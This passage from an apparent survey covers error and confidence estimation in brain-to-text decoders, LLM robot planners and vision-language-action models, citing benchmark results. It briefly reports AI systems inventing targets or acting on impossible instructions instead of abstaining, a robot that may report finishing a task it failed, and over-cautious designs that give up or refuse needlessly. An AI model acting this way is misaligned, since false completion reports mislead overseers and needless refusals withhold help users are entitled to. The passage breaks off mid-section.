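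If infrequent words made up a tenth of what someone said, an overall error rate of 4.2% would mean that about 3.5% of the frequent words and 10.5% of the infrequent ones were wrong. The one-tenth share is invented to show how an average can hide a higher error rate on infrequent words. People tend to need these words for particulars, such as the name of a drug or a street. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (2024) notes that an error does the most damage when it affects a key content word.

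Part of the difficulty probably comes from limited training data. Huang and colleagues' brain decoder was trained on about 19,000 sentences by one speaker, while one of the speech recognisers was trained on 500,000 sentences by many speakers. A rare word may never appear in the smaller set. The language prior adds to the problem because it gives rare words a low probability by definition. Yang and colleagues recommend that decoders keep low-probability options available for names, negation and unusual phrases.

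A decoder could also offer its second choice when it is unsure, but that requires a usable measure of confidence. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* (2025) found that current systems don't reliably distinguish their right predictions from their wrong ones. When the researchers artificially improved the confidence scores without changing the neural decoder's top choices, the final text became substantially more accurate, because the language model could override the decoder only where the decoder was likely to be wrong.

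### Detecting the user's reaction to an error

Unlike a caption system, a brain-to-text device can look for evidence of its errors in the user's brain activity, because the user knows what the sentence should have been and the electrodes are already recording. Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025), in *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*, found that nerve cells in the same region that speech decoders use responded differently when the device displayed a wrong word. Using this activity, the device could identify its own errors with up to 86% accuracy.

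The activity also depended on whether the displayed word differed from the intended one in sound or in meaning. A future decoder might use that information to choose a replacement, perhaps by looking for similar sounds in one case and related meanings in the other.

A detector with 86% accuracy would raise many false alarms if most words were already right. Suppose it catches 86% of wrong words and mistakenly flags 14% of correct ones. In 1,000 words with an error rate of 4.2%, it would flag 36 of the 42 wrong words, along with 134 correct ones. About four in five flags would be false. The same detector would be more useful for judging whole sentences, because a larger share of them contain errors. If 47% of sentences contained a mistake, as T15's did before correction, about 84% of the flagged sentences would contain one. These calculations assume that the detector works equally well on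 words and sentences, which Hou and colleagues' figure doesn't establish.

The detector raises so many false alarms that it would be unwise to let it delete words by itself, because users would lose correct words and have less control than before. It would be better to highlight a doubtful word or hold back the synthetic voice until the user decides.

The signal also depends on the user seeing or hearing the mistake, so the detector can keep a wrong sentence from reaching a listener only if the text first appears on a private screen. A tired user who isn't watching the screen may produce no useful signal.

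Related work on movement suggests that some errors can be detected earlier. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (2026) used data from four people who moved a computer cursor with their brain activity. That activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to go wrong. *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface* (2025) found error signals in a deeper region, the insula, when a movement device failed to follow a person's intention. Neither experiment involved speech, where the language model may introduce a wrong word after the user has finished trying to speak, in which case the brain would have nothing to react to until the word appeared.

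### Confirmation, veto and the cost in speed

Researchers have begun to consider how a device's design affects whether its output counts as the user's own speech. In *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, He, Siok and Wang (2026) ask who should count as the speaker when a language model has helped choose the words, and recommend controls that let the user start, stop, confirm or veto the output. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) also propose showing confidence, letting users undo output and limiting how much the language model may complete. Both reviews present these controls as proposals that still need testing.

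A device that requires confirmation stays silent until the user approves the sentence, while one that offers a veto speaks unless the user cancels in time. If the user is exhausted or the eye tracker slips, requiring confirmation may block a correct sentence, and relying on a veto may let the device speak a wrong one. Confirmation therefore gives stronger grounds for treating a spoken sentence as the user's own.

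T15's device already requires his confirmation, since it speaks only when he selects a button. He does this by looking at the button for half a second to a second, which would reduce his average rate from 56 words a minute to between 51 and 54. If he also needed three seconds to reread each sentence, the rate would fall to about 42. That is still six times as fast as his earlier methods, but natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and other people may change the subject while he checks.

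The device adds a further delay. With the newer decoder, final processing took a median of 1.2 seconds for sentences under 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones. Corrections take more time, even though T15 changed only about one word in eight in the sentences he corrected.

T15 left twice as many sentences "mostly correct" as he corrected. Some of the uncorrected sentences date from before the correction tool existed, and he may never have had others read aloud. Even so, approval may often mean that a sentence is close enough to keep the conversation going. That is reasonable in small talk, and people who speak normally also let slips pass. Approval is weaker evidence of what someone meant when the sentence concerns a will or a medical treatment. In those cases, a listener could ask the user to confirm the decision again in different words.

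Users can also make mistakes when they confirm decoded sentences. T15 estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button for less than 1% of sentences. The system trains on sentences he marks as correct, so a mistaken approval could teach the decoder to repeat the error.

Newer devices that produce a voice while the user is still trying to speak make confirmation harder, because the listener hears the first words before there is a complete sentence to approve. They allow more natural conversation, but the user can only interrupt or retract what the device has said. A device could let the user switch between immediate speech among friends and confirmation in a clinic. Even in a clinic, urgent phrases such as "I can't breathe" may need to skip confirmation, because a false alarm would probably do much less harm than waiting for approval.

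## Language models that plan and control physical devices

T15 could read a sentence before his device spoke it, but someone who tells a household robot to tidy the kitchen usually learns how the robot has interpreted the request only when it starts to move. If the robot has wrong information about the room, the first sign may be its gripper reaching for the wrong object.

### How a false belief reaches the motor

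In a robot with a planner, an error passes through several programs before anything moves. *SafeMind* (2025) divides the work into four stages and writes the result as

actions = A(P(T(u), E(i)), i)

where u is the instruction and i is the camera image. T works out what the task is, E describes the scene, P writes a plan, and A turns the plan into actions.

P receives only E's description of the image, so a nonexistent dishwasher can enter the plan from E, which may mistake a dark cupboard for one, or from P itself. Either way, A receives a well-formed plan. In this design A also receives the image, so it may detect the conflict. In the systems that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, the software that acts on the goals can work out how to reach a cupboard, but nothing prompts it to check whether the knives belong there.

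A vision-language-action model takes in the latest camera images, the instruction and usually the position of the robot's arm, and produces a *chunk*, a short series of movements, with no written plan to inspect. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then the cycle repeats with new images. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the newer models that generate continuous values instead of RT-2's integers. π0.5 joins a vision-language network to an action expert, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 joins one to a second network that generates the motion. Both start from random numbers and adjust them over several steps into a smooth movement.

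When a language model controls a robot arm, an error about its surroundings exists only in the model's internal activity until the arm moves. Some recent designs, called *world action models*, also predict what the camera will show next, which can make the error visible. In one example from *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026), the model predicted that a door was closed when it was open, so the robot made the wrong movement and got stuck.

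Vision-language-action models mostly learn by imitating demonstrations. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends with the task completed, and that some developers also delete the moments when the robot is still. The training data therefore contain no example of a robot that should stay still. Similarly, the text that language models learn from contains too few examples of "I don't know", but robot models often have no later training stage that teaches them to decline.

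A model can also make errors without being wrong about the room. Most of these models do not check whether a movement is physically possible, and *PhysReflect-VLA* (2026) warns that small errors can build up until the robot can't recover. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) traces some impossible movements to the models' design. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or right. If a model turns random numbers smoothly into paths and can produce both paths, some numbers in between will produce one that hits the obstacle.

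### Goals for objects that are not there

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often planners write goals for missing objects by giving 12 models 2,574 prompts from two simulated homes, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In each prompt, they created a mismatch between the task and the scene by mentioning an extra object that the scene lacked, removing an object that the task needed, renaming objects in the scene list, or substituting an unrelated scene with none of the needed objects.

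The main measure is the share of objects in the model's output that are missing from the scene. If a plan mentions a table, a plate, soap and a washing machine, and only the washing machine is missing, the rate is 25%. These are the rates for five of the models in VirtualHome.

| Model | No mismatch | Extra object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | All needed objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
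| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Not all of these errors would affect a robot equally. When the scene list contained a "pail", a goal that used the word "bucket" counted as a hallucination. Software that matches exact names would reject that goal, but the object was in the room, so Claude's 31.0% is less worrying than it seems. In another case, the model was told to shelve some books without bumping into a printer, but the scene had no printer. The model added a goal of not touching the printer, which would do no harm.

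The errors in the last column are the most serious because the models should have written no goals at all. The column may also understate the problem, since mentioning many real objects lowers a plan's rate. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also measured the share of missing objects that appeared in the output. When every needed object was missing, that share was 60% for Llama-3.3-70B and 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

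Extended reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 36.0% to 18.4% when the researchers turned its reasoning off. The written reasoning of some smaller models suggests why. One model noted that a washing machine "isn't listed in the initial objects" but included it anyway because "it's implied" by the task.

The researchers also tried to make three smaller models correct themselves. They used a general hint that the answer was inconsistent with the scene and a more specific one that named the missing objects. When all the objects needed for a task were missing, the models initially mentioned 66–71% of them. This fell to 55–61% after the general hint and 25–42% after the specific one. The specific hint worked much better for extra objects that the task didn't need, cutting mentions from 61–81% to about 5% or less. A model may therefore still plan to use an object that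 the task depends on, even after being told that this particular object is absent. Any software that can produce the specific hint could reject the goal instead.

Adding a picture of the room helped a little. Three models that accept images mentioned 30–41% of the extra objects when given only the text list, and 24–36% when also given the picture. They did slightly worse with only the picture than with the list. The researchers did not try pictures with the other mismatches.

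### Plans that name only real objects

A plan can be wrong even when every object it names is in the scene. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, the scene had no washing machine, and the model set a goal involving the shower instead. In another, the instruction was to wax the dust off a vehicle, but the scene had no vehicle, and the model set goals of removing dust from a bed and a door.

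These substitutions were common. When every needed object was absent, only 19% of Llama-3.3-70B's outputs that mentioned no missing object declined the task or left the goals empty. The figure was 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the researchers removed only some of the needed objects, even Gemini 2.0 Flash declined in just 20% of such outputs. The researchers counted abstention as the correct response, although some partial plans may be useful, such as washing the clothes that are there.

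Plans can also fail when nothing is missing. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six models on 100 recipes in a simulated kitchen. The simulator blocked impossible steps, such as picking up an egg with a full hand, but it also tracked effects that trigger no error message. For example, a robot might contaminate a salad by cutting it on an unwashed board it had used for raw chicken, even though it could carry out every step.

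GPT-5.4 included a step that the simulator would block in 74% of its plans and a hidden error in 56%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest plans with hidden errors, at 29%, but nearly all of these contained an error that no later step could repair. The totals depend on the simulator's strict rules, which count an open refrigerator or an unwashed eggshell as a failure.

Giving the model feedback from the simulator after each step removed most of the blocked steps but made the hidden errors worse. The following figures are for GPT-5.4.

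| Method | Blocked steps per plan | Hidden errors per plan | Plans with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Act, read the feedback, continue (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Predict the effects of each step before writing it | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

The simulator gave no feedback about contamination, so the model could not react to it. The extra steps the model took to get around obstacles also created more chances to contaminate something. Asking the model to predict effects helped mainly because the prompt also told it to look for hazards. When Lu and colleagues had it track only the state of the kitchen, hidden errors stayed at 1.13 per plan.

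### Newer planners and impossible instructions

More recent planners also tend to act when they should decline. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) paired 1,250 photos from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some instructions named an absent object, such as a rubber duck. Others were ambiguous, contradictory or physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Each model had to respond as a robot's planner, but its responses were not carried out on a robot.

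Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often of the six models, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Across the six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was absent but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. Picking one at random may be reasonable if the instruction is to move "the wooden block" and there are three, but it would be dangerous if the object were a medicine bottle.

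GPT-5.4's most common type of failure, with 964 cases, was choosing arbitrarily between possible targets. In another 430 cases, it invented a target. As in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, more reasoning led to worse results, possibly because it gave the models more opportunity to find a workaround.

Yeke and colleagues changed the prompt by adding a rule that the planner should abstain in such cases, along with an example of each type. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, this raised the abstention rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 93.6% and that of GPT-5.4 Mini from 15.4% to 88.6%. So the models could recognise most of the bad instructions, but did not treat declining as an option by default.

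Every instruction in the test called for abstention, however, so a planner that declined everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't show how many ordinary requests the same prompt would block. This is a concern because *VLN-NF* (2026) found that merely adding a "not found" option can make robots give up too early when they search for an object that may not exist. Yeke and colleagues also counted 287 of GPT-5.4's plans as failures because they proposed to look for the object and then act. A photo can't show what is in the next room, so looking first might be sensible in a real home, provided that the robot stops if it finds nothing.

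### Robots that reach for the usual object

Vision-language-action models make a similar mistake when they control robot arms. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene and asked a model to pick it up. The arm went to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

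A model can ignore its instructions and still score well on standard tests, because many training sets pair each scene with only one task. The model can then infer the task from the scene with little help from the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them.

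Jiang and colleagues tested this both in simulation and on real robots. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was in view and within the arm's reach. The table shows the share of attempts in which the arm reached for each object.

| Model and setting | Object now requested | Usual object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
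| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With the usual instructions, π0.5 and GR00T both completed about 98% of the tasks in the same simulated set. On the real robots, π0.5 picked up the wrong object in 74.2% of attempts and GR00T in 90.8%. The movements were skilful and complete, so a person watching would have had no sign of the error until the arm neared the wrong object.

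Jiang and colleagues could tell with high accuracy from the models' internal activity which object the new instruction named, but this information rarely determined where the arm went. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found that when researchers swapped the requested object with another, five of six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. Models in the π family seemed to link an object's name to its location in training. However, Jiang and colleagues' results for π0.5 suggest that the arm's movement depends more on the scene than on the words, so the mechanism is not settled.

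The training data probably explain much of the behaviour. Jang and colleagues used ten simulated tasks that share one kitchen layout, so a model can learn to distinguish them only by the instruction. On these tasks, two versions of GR00T N1.7 followed a switched instruction correctly in 92% and 96% of runs. But when given impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese", both versions moved every time instead of declining, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs. One version also received instructions that named absent objects, and it completed an unrequested task in 63.5% of runs. With a blank instruction, all six models in the study moved in every run, and five completed a task in 30.5–94.0% of runs.

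Prompting worked well for planners but failed for these robot models. Jang and colleagues put the words "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, and none of the six models held still. In one of them, SmolVLA, the added words cut success on ordinary tasks from 75.5% to 1.0%. These models seem to use the words only to select a movement, whereas a planner's language model has been trained extensively to follow written rules.

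Jang and colleagues also retrained GR00T with examples of holding still when the instruction was blank, vague or random letters. The retrained versions completed no tasks in 1,800 runs with such inputs, although the arm often drifted. But when the instruction named an absent object, they still completed an unrequested task in 66–70% of runs, slightly more often than before retraining.

*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) reports tests of two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, on a robot arm made of soft materials. The models stopped partway through a task instead of handling the wrong object. OpenVLA-OFT also succeeded in 70% of trials that required a choice between objects. The researchers credit this to a component that ties the model's visual processing more closely to the instruction.

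### Carrying an object that the gripper missed

A robot can also begin with the right target, fail to grasp it, and continue as if it had succeeded. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this error in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*. In simulation, a model called OpenVLA closed its gripper on empty air in 70% of runs, moved towards the destination with nothing in the gripper in 38%, and opened the empty gripper there in 16%. For π0.5, in a different simulator, the figures were 39%, 7.6% and 1.9%.

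These rates are for OpenVLA on a few pick-and-place tasks with altered lighting and backgrounds, so they are not typical failure rates. The researchers inferred the false belief from the robot's movement, but a model that had only learned to lift after closing the gripper would move the same way. Whatever the cause, one missed grasp leads to a series of wrong actions. If the robot's next step is to pour from the bottle it failed to grasp, nothing comes out, and if it keeps no record of the failure, it may report that it finished the task.

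Lee and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that appeared mainly during these failures, and retrained the models to suppress them. The share of runs with at least one such failure fell from 70.0% to 44.0% for OpenVLA and from 40.0% to 22.9% for π0.5, and both models completed more tasks. In 50 runs on a real robot arm, retraining cut these failures by an average of 22 percentage points. A much simpler safeguard, measuring the gripper's opening, may catch many of the rest, because a gripper that has closed completely is usually empty.

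### Errors in people's homes

The wrong pickups on real robots are documented failures, but they happened in experiments, and the researchers did not report any injuries. The contaminated salad existed only in a simulator. The scenes in *SafeMind* are further still from real incidents. In one, a robot is told to turn on a microwave with a cat inside, and an image generator made the picture. Such scenes can test whether a model recognises a hazard, but they do not show how often the hazard occurs.

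Home cameras provide everyday examples, though the errors are in descriptions rather than actions. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, its AI can replace a general label such as "activity or animal detected" with a more specific one such as "dog barking and digging in garden". The technology site Android Authority collected complaints about Home Brief, a feature that summarises what the cameras recorded. One user received a summary that did not match a day when nobody was home. Another wrote that the system reported a passing car's lights as a person moving in the room, and a third received raccoon alerts for animals that were obviously cats. These individual reports can't show how common the errors are, but they do show that adding detail can introduce errors, since "activity detected" would have been an accurate label for the car's lights.

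No device acted on these descriptions in the reported cases. If a householder used them to control other devices, unlocking a door would need a far more reliable description than turning on a light.

The robot experiments used arms and grippers on household objects. Their error rates don't apply to other machines, such as cars or infusion pumps, which have different sensors, different software and much less opportunity to retry after an error.

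## Estimating how likely an output is to be wrong

Under the threshold rule, a device should act only when its chance of being right is high enough, such as 99% when the error penalty is 99. Software therefore needs to estimate that chance for every output. It can base the estimate on the token probabilities, a confidence figure that the model writes, agreement among several answers to the same question, or the model's internal activity. All of these estimates tend to fail on mistakes that the model makes every time.

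### Calibration and ranking

Suppose an app reads 20 medicine labels and gives each reading a confidence of 90%, 60% or 30%. The results below are invented.

| Confidence | Readings | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 points |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 10 points |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, with each group weighted by its size:

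ECE = 10/20 × 0.20 + 5/20 × 0 + 5/20 × 0.10 = 0.125

The app's confidence is therefore off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Real confidence figures take many values, so researchers sort them into ranges, or bins, and the ECE depends on the bins they choose. If all 20 readings were in one bin, the ECE would be only 0.075, the difference between the average confidence of 67.5% and the 60% of readings that were right. It would be lower because underconfidence in the bottom row would cancel some of the overconfidence in the top row.

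A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. If the app gave every reading 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the user still couldn't tell which readings to trust. To be useful for that, the scores must be higher for right readings than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The app in the table has an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for an app that always gives 60%.

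A model can also rank outputs fairly well even when it is very poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures, and then had it try. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%), giving an ECE of 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. The model had picked the problems itself as ones it had at least an even chance of solving, so the test doesn't show how it rates problems it would give a lower chance.

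Good ranking is enough to choose the most doubtful tenth of a device's outputs for a person to check, but a 99% confidence threshold also requires calibration. Calibration is easier to fix than ranking. A common method, *Platt scaling*, fits an S-shaped curve to past outputs with known results and uses it to convert raw scores into probabilities. The curve keeps the outputs in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking.

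### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The estimate that needs the least computation averages or multiplies the probabilities the model gave each token as it wrote. The result measures how predictable the wording was, which is only indirectly related to whether the answer is true. If a model assigns a high probability to one dose but splits it among "50 mg", "fifty milligrams" and "It's 50 mg", each version looks doubtful. In a longer sentence such as "The label on the box says 50 mg", averaging makes a doubtful number look more certain, because the predictable words around it raise the average.

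Reasoning can reverse the relationship between a model's confidence in an answer and whether the answer is correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode on and off. A high probability for the final answer tended to indicate a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

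Companies often withhold token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. That percentage is also text the model predicts, and it may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

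Some larger models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact words of books and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a particular day. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and both poor calibration and poor ranking raise the score.

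Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test. It gave nearly every answer a confidence of either about 25% or 80–100%.

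### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is unsure will often give different answers when software asks the same question several times. A plain comparison of the text would treat "50 mg" and "fifty milligrams" as a disagreement, so *semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning. Software collects, say, ten answers, and a language model puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In its simplest form, the entropy is

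H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean 50 mg, the entropy is zero. If five mean 50 mg, three mean 5 mg and two mean 500 mg, it is 1.03, and the app should treat the reading as doubtful. The method needs only the model's text, but ten answers cost about ten times as much computing as one.

### Probes on internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is right. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes how to build one for a model that judges computer programs. The researchers run the model on examples with known results and record the activity in one layer just before it gives its verdict. They then fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each recorded number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability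 that the verdict is right.

A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be right before the model starts generating it. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activity of open models that had read a trivia question but not yet generated a token. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. An app could in principle use such a probe to decline a question before generating an answer, although these tests used text, not photos.

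The result also suggests that a model's activity contains information about errors that its stated confidence leaves out. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that reads an accuracy estimate from the model's activity, then adjusts the activity so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. The method reduced calibration error in every model the researchers tested.

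Probes require access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong. They may also fail on kinds of tasks they weren't built for. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites a finding that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as different tests of factual recall, but not between very different ones.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on *self-consistent errors*, meaning wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

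| Method | Errors that varied | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on a different set of questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on repeated errors, because ten identical answers have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. The probe did better but still lost much of its accuracy, so these mistakes are hard to tell from correct answers even using the model's internal activity.

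Larger models made fewer errors that varied between answers, but errors that stayed the same held level or became slightly more common as models grew to 72 billion parameters. Checking for disagreement between answers may therefore miss a larger share of a big model's mistakes.

Reasoning has a similar effect. In Althoubi's tests of a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 49% of the time with reasoning on and 30% with it off. The model was also wrong much less often with reasoning on, so the extra disagreement from turning it off would not be worth the extra errors.

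Comparing different models can help, since they tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues made use of this difference by passing the first model's answer to a second model and combining probes on both. But these were factual questions, and a second model may help much less when both work from the same blurred photo.

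### Estimating doubt about a photo

Uncertainty about a photo depends partly on the question. "Is that a calico cat?" has two possible answers, while "What letter is on the bottle?" has 26. Chun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, combine the range of possible answers with how many of them fit the image:

u = log K + 2 log Z₁ − log Z₂

K is the number of answers the question allows, Z₁ is the average probability that an allowed answer fits the photo, and Z₂ is the average of those probabilities squared. In the simplest case, r of the K answers clearly fit and the rest clearly don't. Z₁ and Z₂ then both equal r/K, and the uncertainty u is log r. If one letter fits, u is zero, and if four fit, it is log 4. If the bottle is so blurred that all 26 letters fit equally well, u rises to log 26.

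To train the estimator, the researchers collected 200,000 image-question pairs, with 32 candidate answers for each, and asked a multimodal model whether each candidate was correct. A small added network then learned to predict the parts of the formula from the image and question alone, so it can give its estimate without generating an answer.

The table compares AUROCs for Qwen3-VL 8B, an open multimodal model. The middle column gives the average over three sets of questions about photos. The last column is for the task of identifying questions that couldn't be answered from photos taken by blind people.

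| Estimator | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is correct | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| COMET | 0.80 | 0.80 |

COMET's lead is large, but it would have to flag 69% of the answerable questions to flag 95% of the unanswerable ones. Its training relies on a model's own judgement of which answers fit, so it may also miss mistakes that the model repeats.

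Chun and colleagues caution that good results on their benchmarks don't show which answers people can safely act on or when the system should decline to answer. They note that with a medication label, false confidence could lead someone to take the wrong dose, while a needless refusal could delay access to legible instructions. An AUROC contains no error penalty, so developers can't use it to weigh these harms against each other. Chun and colleagues recommend that developers measure both kinds of error in the conditions where people will use the system, and provide another way to get or verify an answer.

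### A robot's confidence before and during a task

Several of these methods are hard to use on robots. A robot can't carry out a task ten times to see whether the results agree, and current vision-language-action models can't reliably answer questions about their own confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore used token probabilities. OpenVLA, for example, chooses one token for each of seven dimensions of movement, and its confidence is the average probability of the chosen tokens:

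c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇)/7

The researchers calculated this before the first movement and treated it as the chance that the robot would complete the whole task. Training does not guarantee that this estimate matches the robot's actual chance of success, because the model learns to predict the next movement, not the final outcome.

They tested four models in LIBERO, a simulator of everyday handling tasks, with 500 trials for each group of tasks. The table compares tasks with one object, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, with a group that includes longer tasks, such as putting both soup and tomato sauce in the basket.

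| Model | Success, one object | ECE, one object | Success, longer tasks | ECE, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 88.0% | 0.060 | 53.2% | 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 93.6% | 0.046 | 77.2% | 0.175 |
| UniVLA | 96.2% | 0.082 | 93.2% | 0.134 |
| NORA | 96.0% | 0.210 | 67.4% | 0.184 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct were generally better calibrated on tasks where they succeeded more often. If all of OpenVLA's calibration error on the longer tasks was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 91% when it succeeded just over half the time. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. NORA's ECE of 0.210 on tasks with one object must mostly reflect underconfidence, since it completed 96% of them. An underconfident robot would stop or ask for help needlessly. Zollo and Zemel suggest that OpenVLA and MolmoAct behave more predictably because their tokens represent movements directly, whereas the other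 two compress movements into codes.

OpenVLA's confidence calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. A likely reason for the late decline is that the model can be confident about its next movement after the task has already failed.

In one run, a robot was told to put a wine bottle on a rack. Confidence dropped between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the robot touched the bottle, and the robot later knocked it over. A rule that halted the arm when confidence was below a threshold and an object was near might have prevented this. In another run, confidence fell below the same threshold during a grasp, but the robot succeeded. The researchers calculated these percentages after each run had ended, so a real robot would need to estimate its progress.

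### Rephrased instructions and separate corrections

Zollo and Zemel also tested whether confidence depended on the wording of the instruction. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20 versions of each instruction and averaged the model's confidence over them, while the robot followed only the original. On three groups of tasks, this cut OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053, from 0.060 to 0.036 and from 0.151 to 0.116. The other models' results changed little, and MolmoAct's ECE rose from 0.113 to 0.114. Even for OpenVLA, the Brier score improved by only 3–4%, so the averaging probably corrected the overall level of confidence more than it helped to identify the runs that would fail.

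Calibration error also varied across the dimensions of movement, and was up to twice as large in some as in others. This may be because nearly every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, while few include a large turn of the wrist. Fitting a separate Platt curve to each dimension consistently worked better than fitting one to the average. It reduced the ECE by almost 20% in some cases, without changing the movements.

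All these tests took place in simulation, with models trained for the same groups of tasks. Zollo and Zemel warn against treating the results as evidence that the robots would be safe in the real world.

### Confidence without action tokens

Models such as π0.5 generate continuous movements, so they have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how familiar a situation is. It gives each moment in a set of successful demonstrations a random label, a string of +1s and −1s, and trains a small network to predict the labels from the robot model's internal activity.

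If a situation occurs only once, the network can learn its label exactly. If it occurs n times with different labels, the best prediction is the average of those labels, and the mean of that prediction's squared entries is about 1/n. A small mean therefore indicates that many successful demonstrations included a similar situation. The network also accounts for the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot has lifted something. Platt scaling, fitted to both successful and failed runs, converts the mean into a chance of success.

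These are the results for π0.5 in LIBERO.

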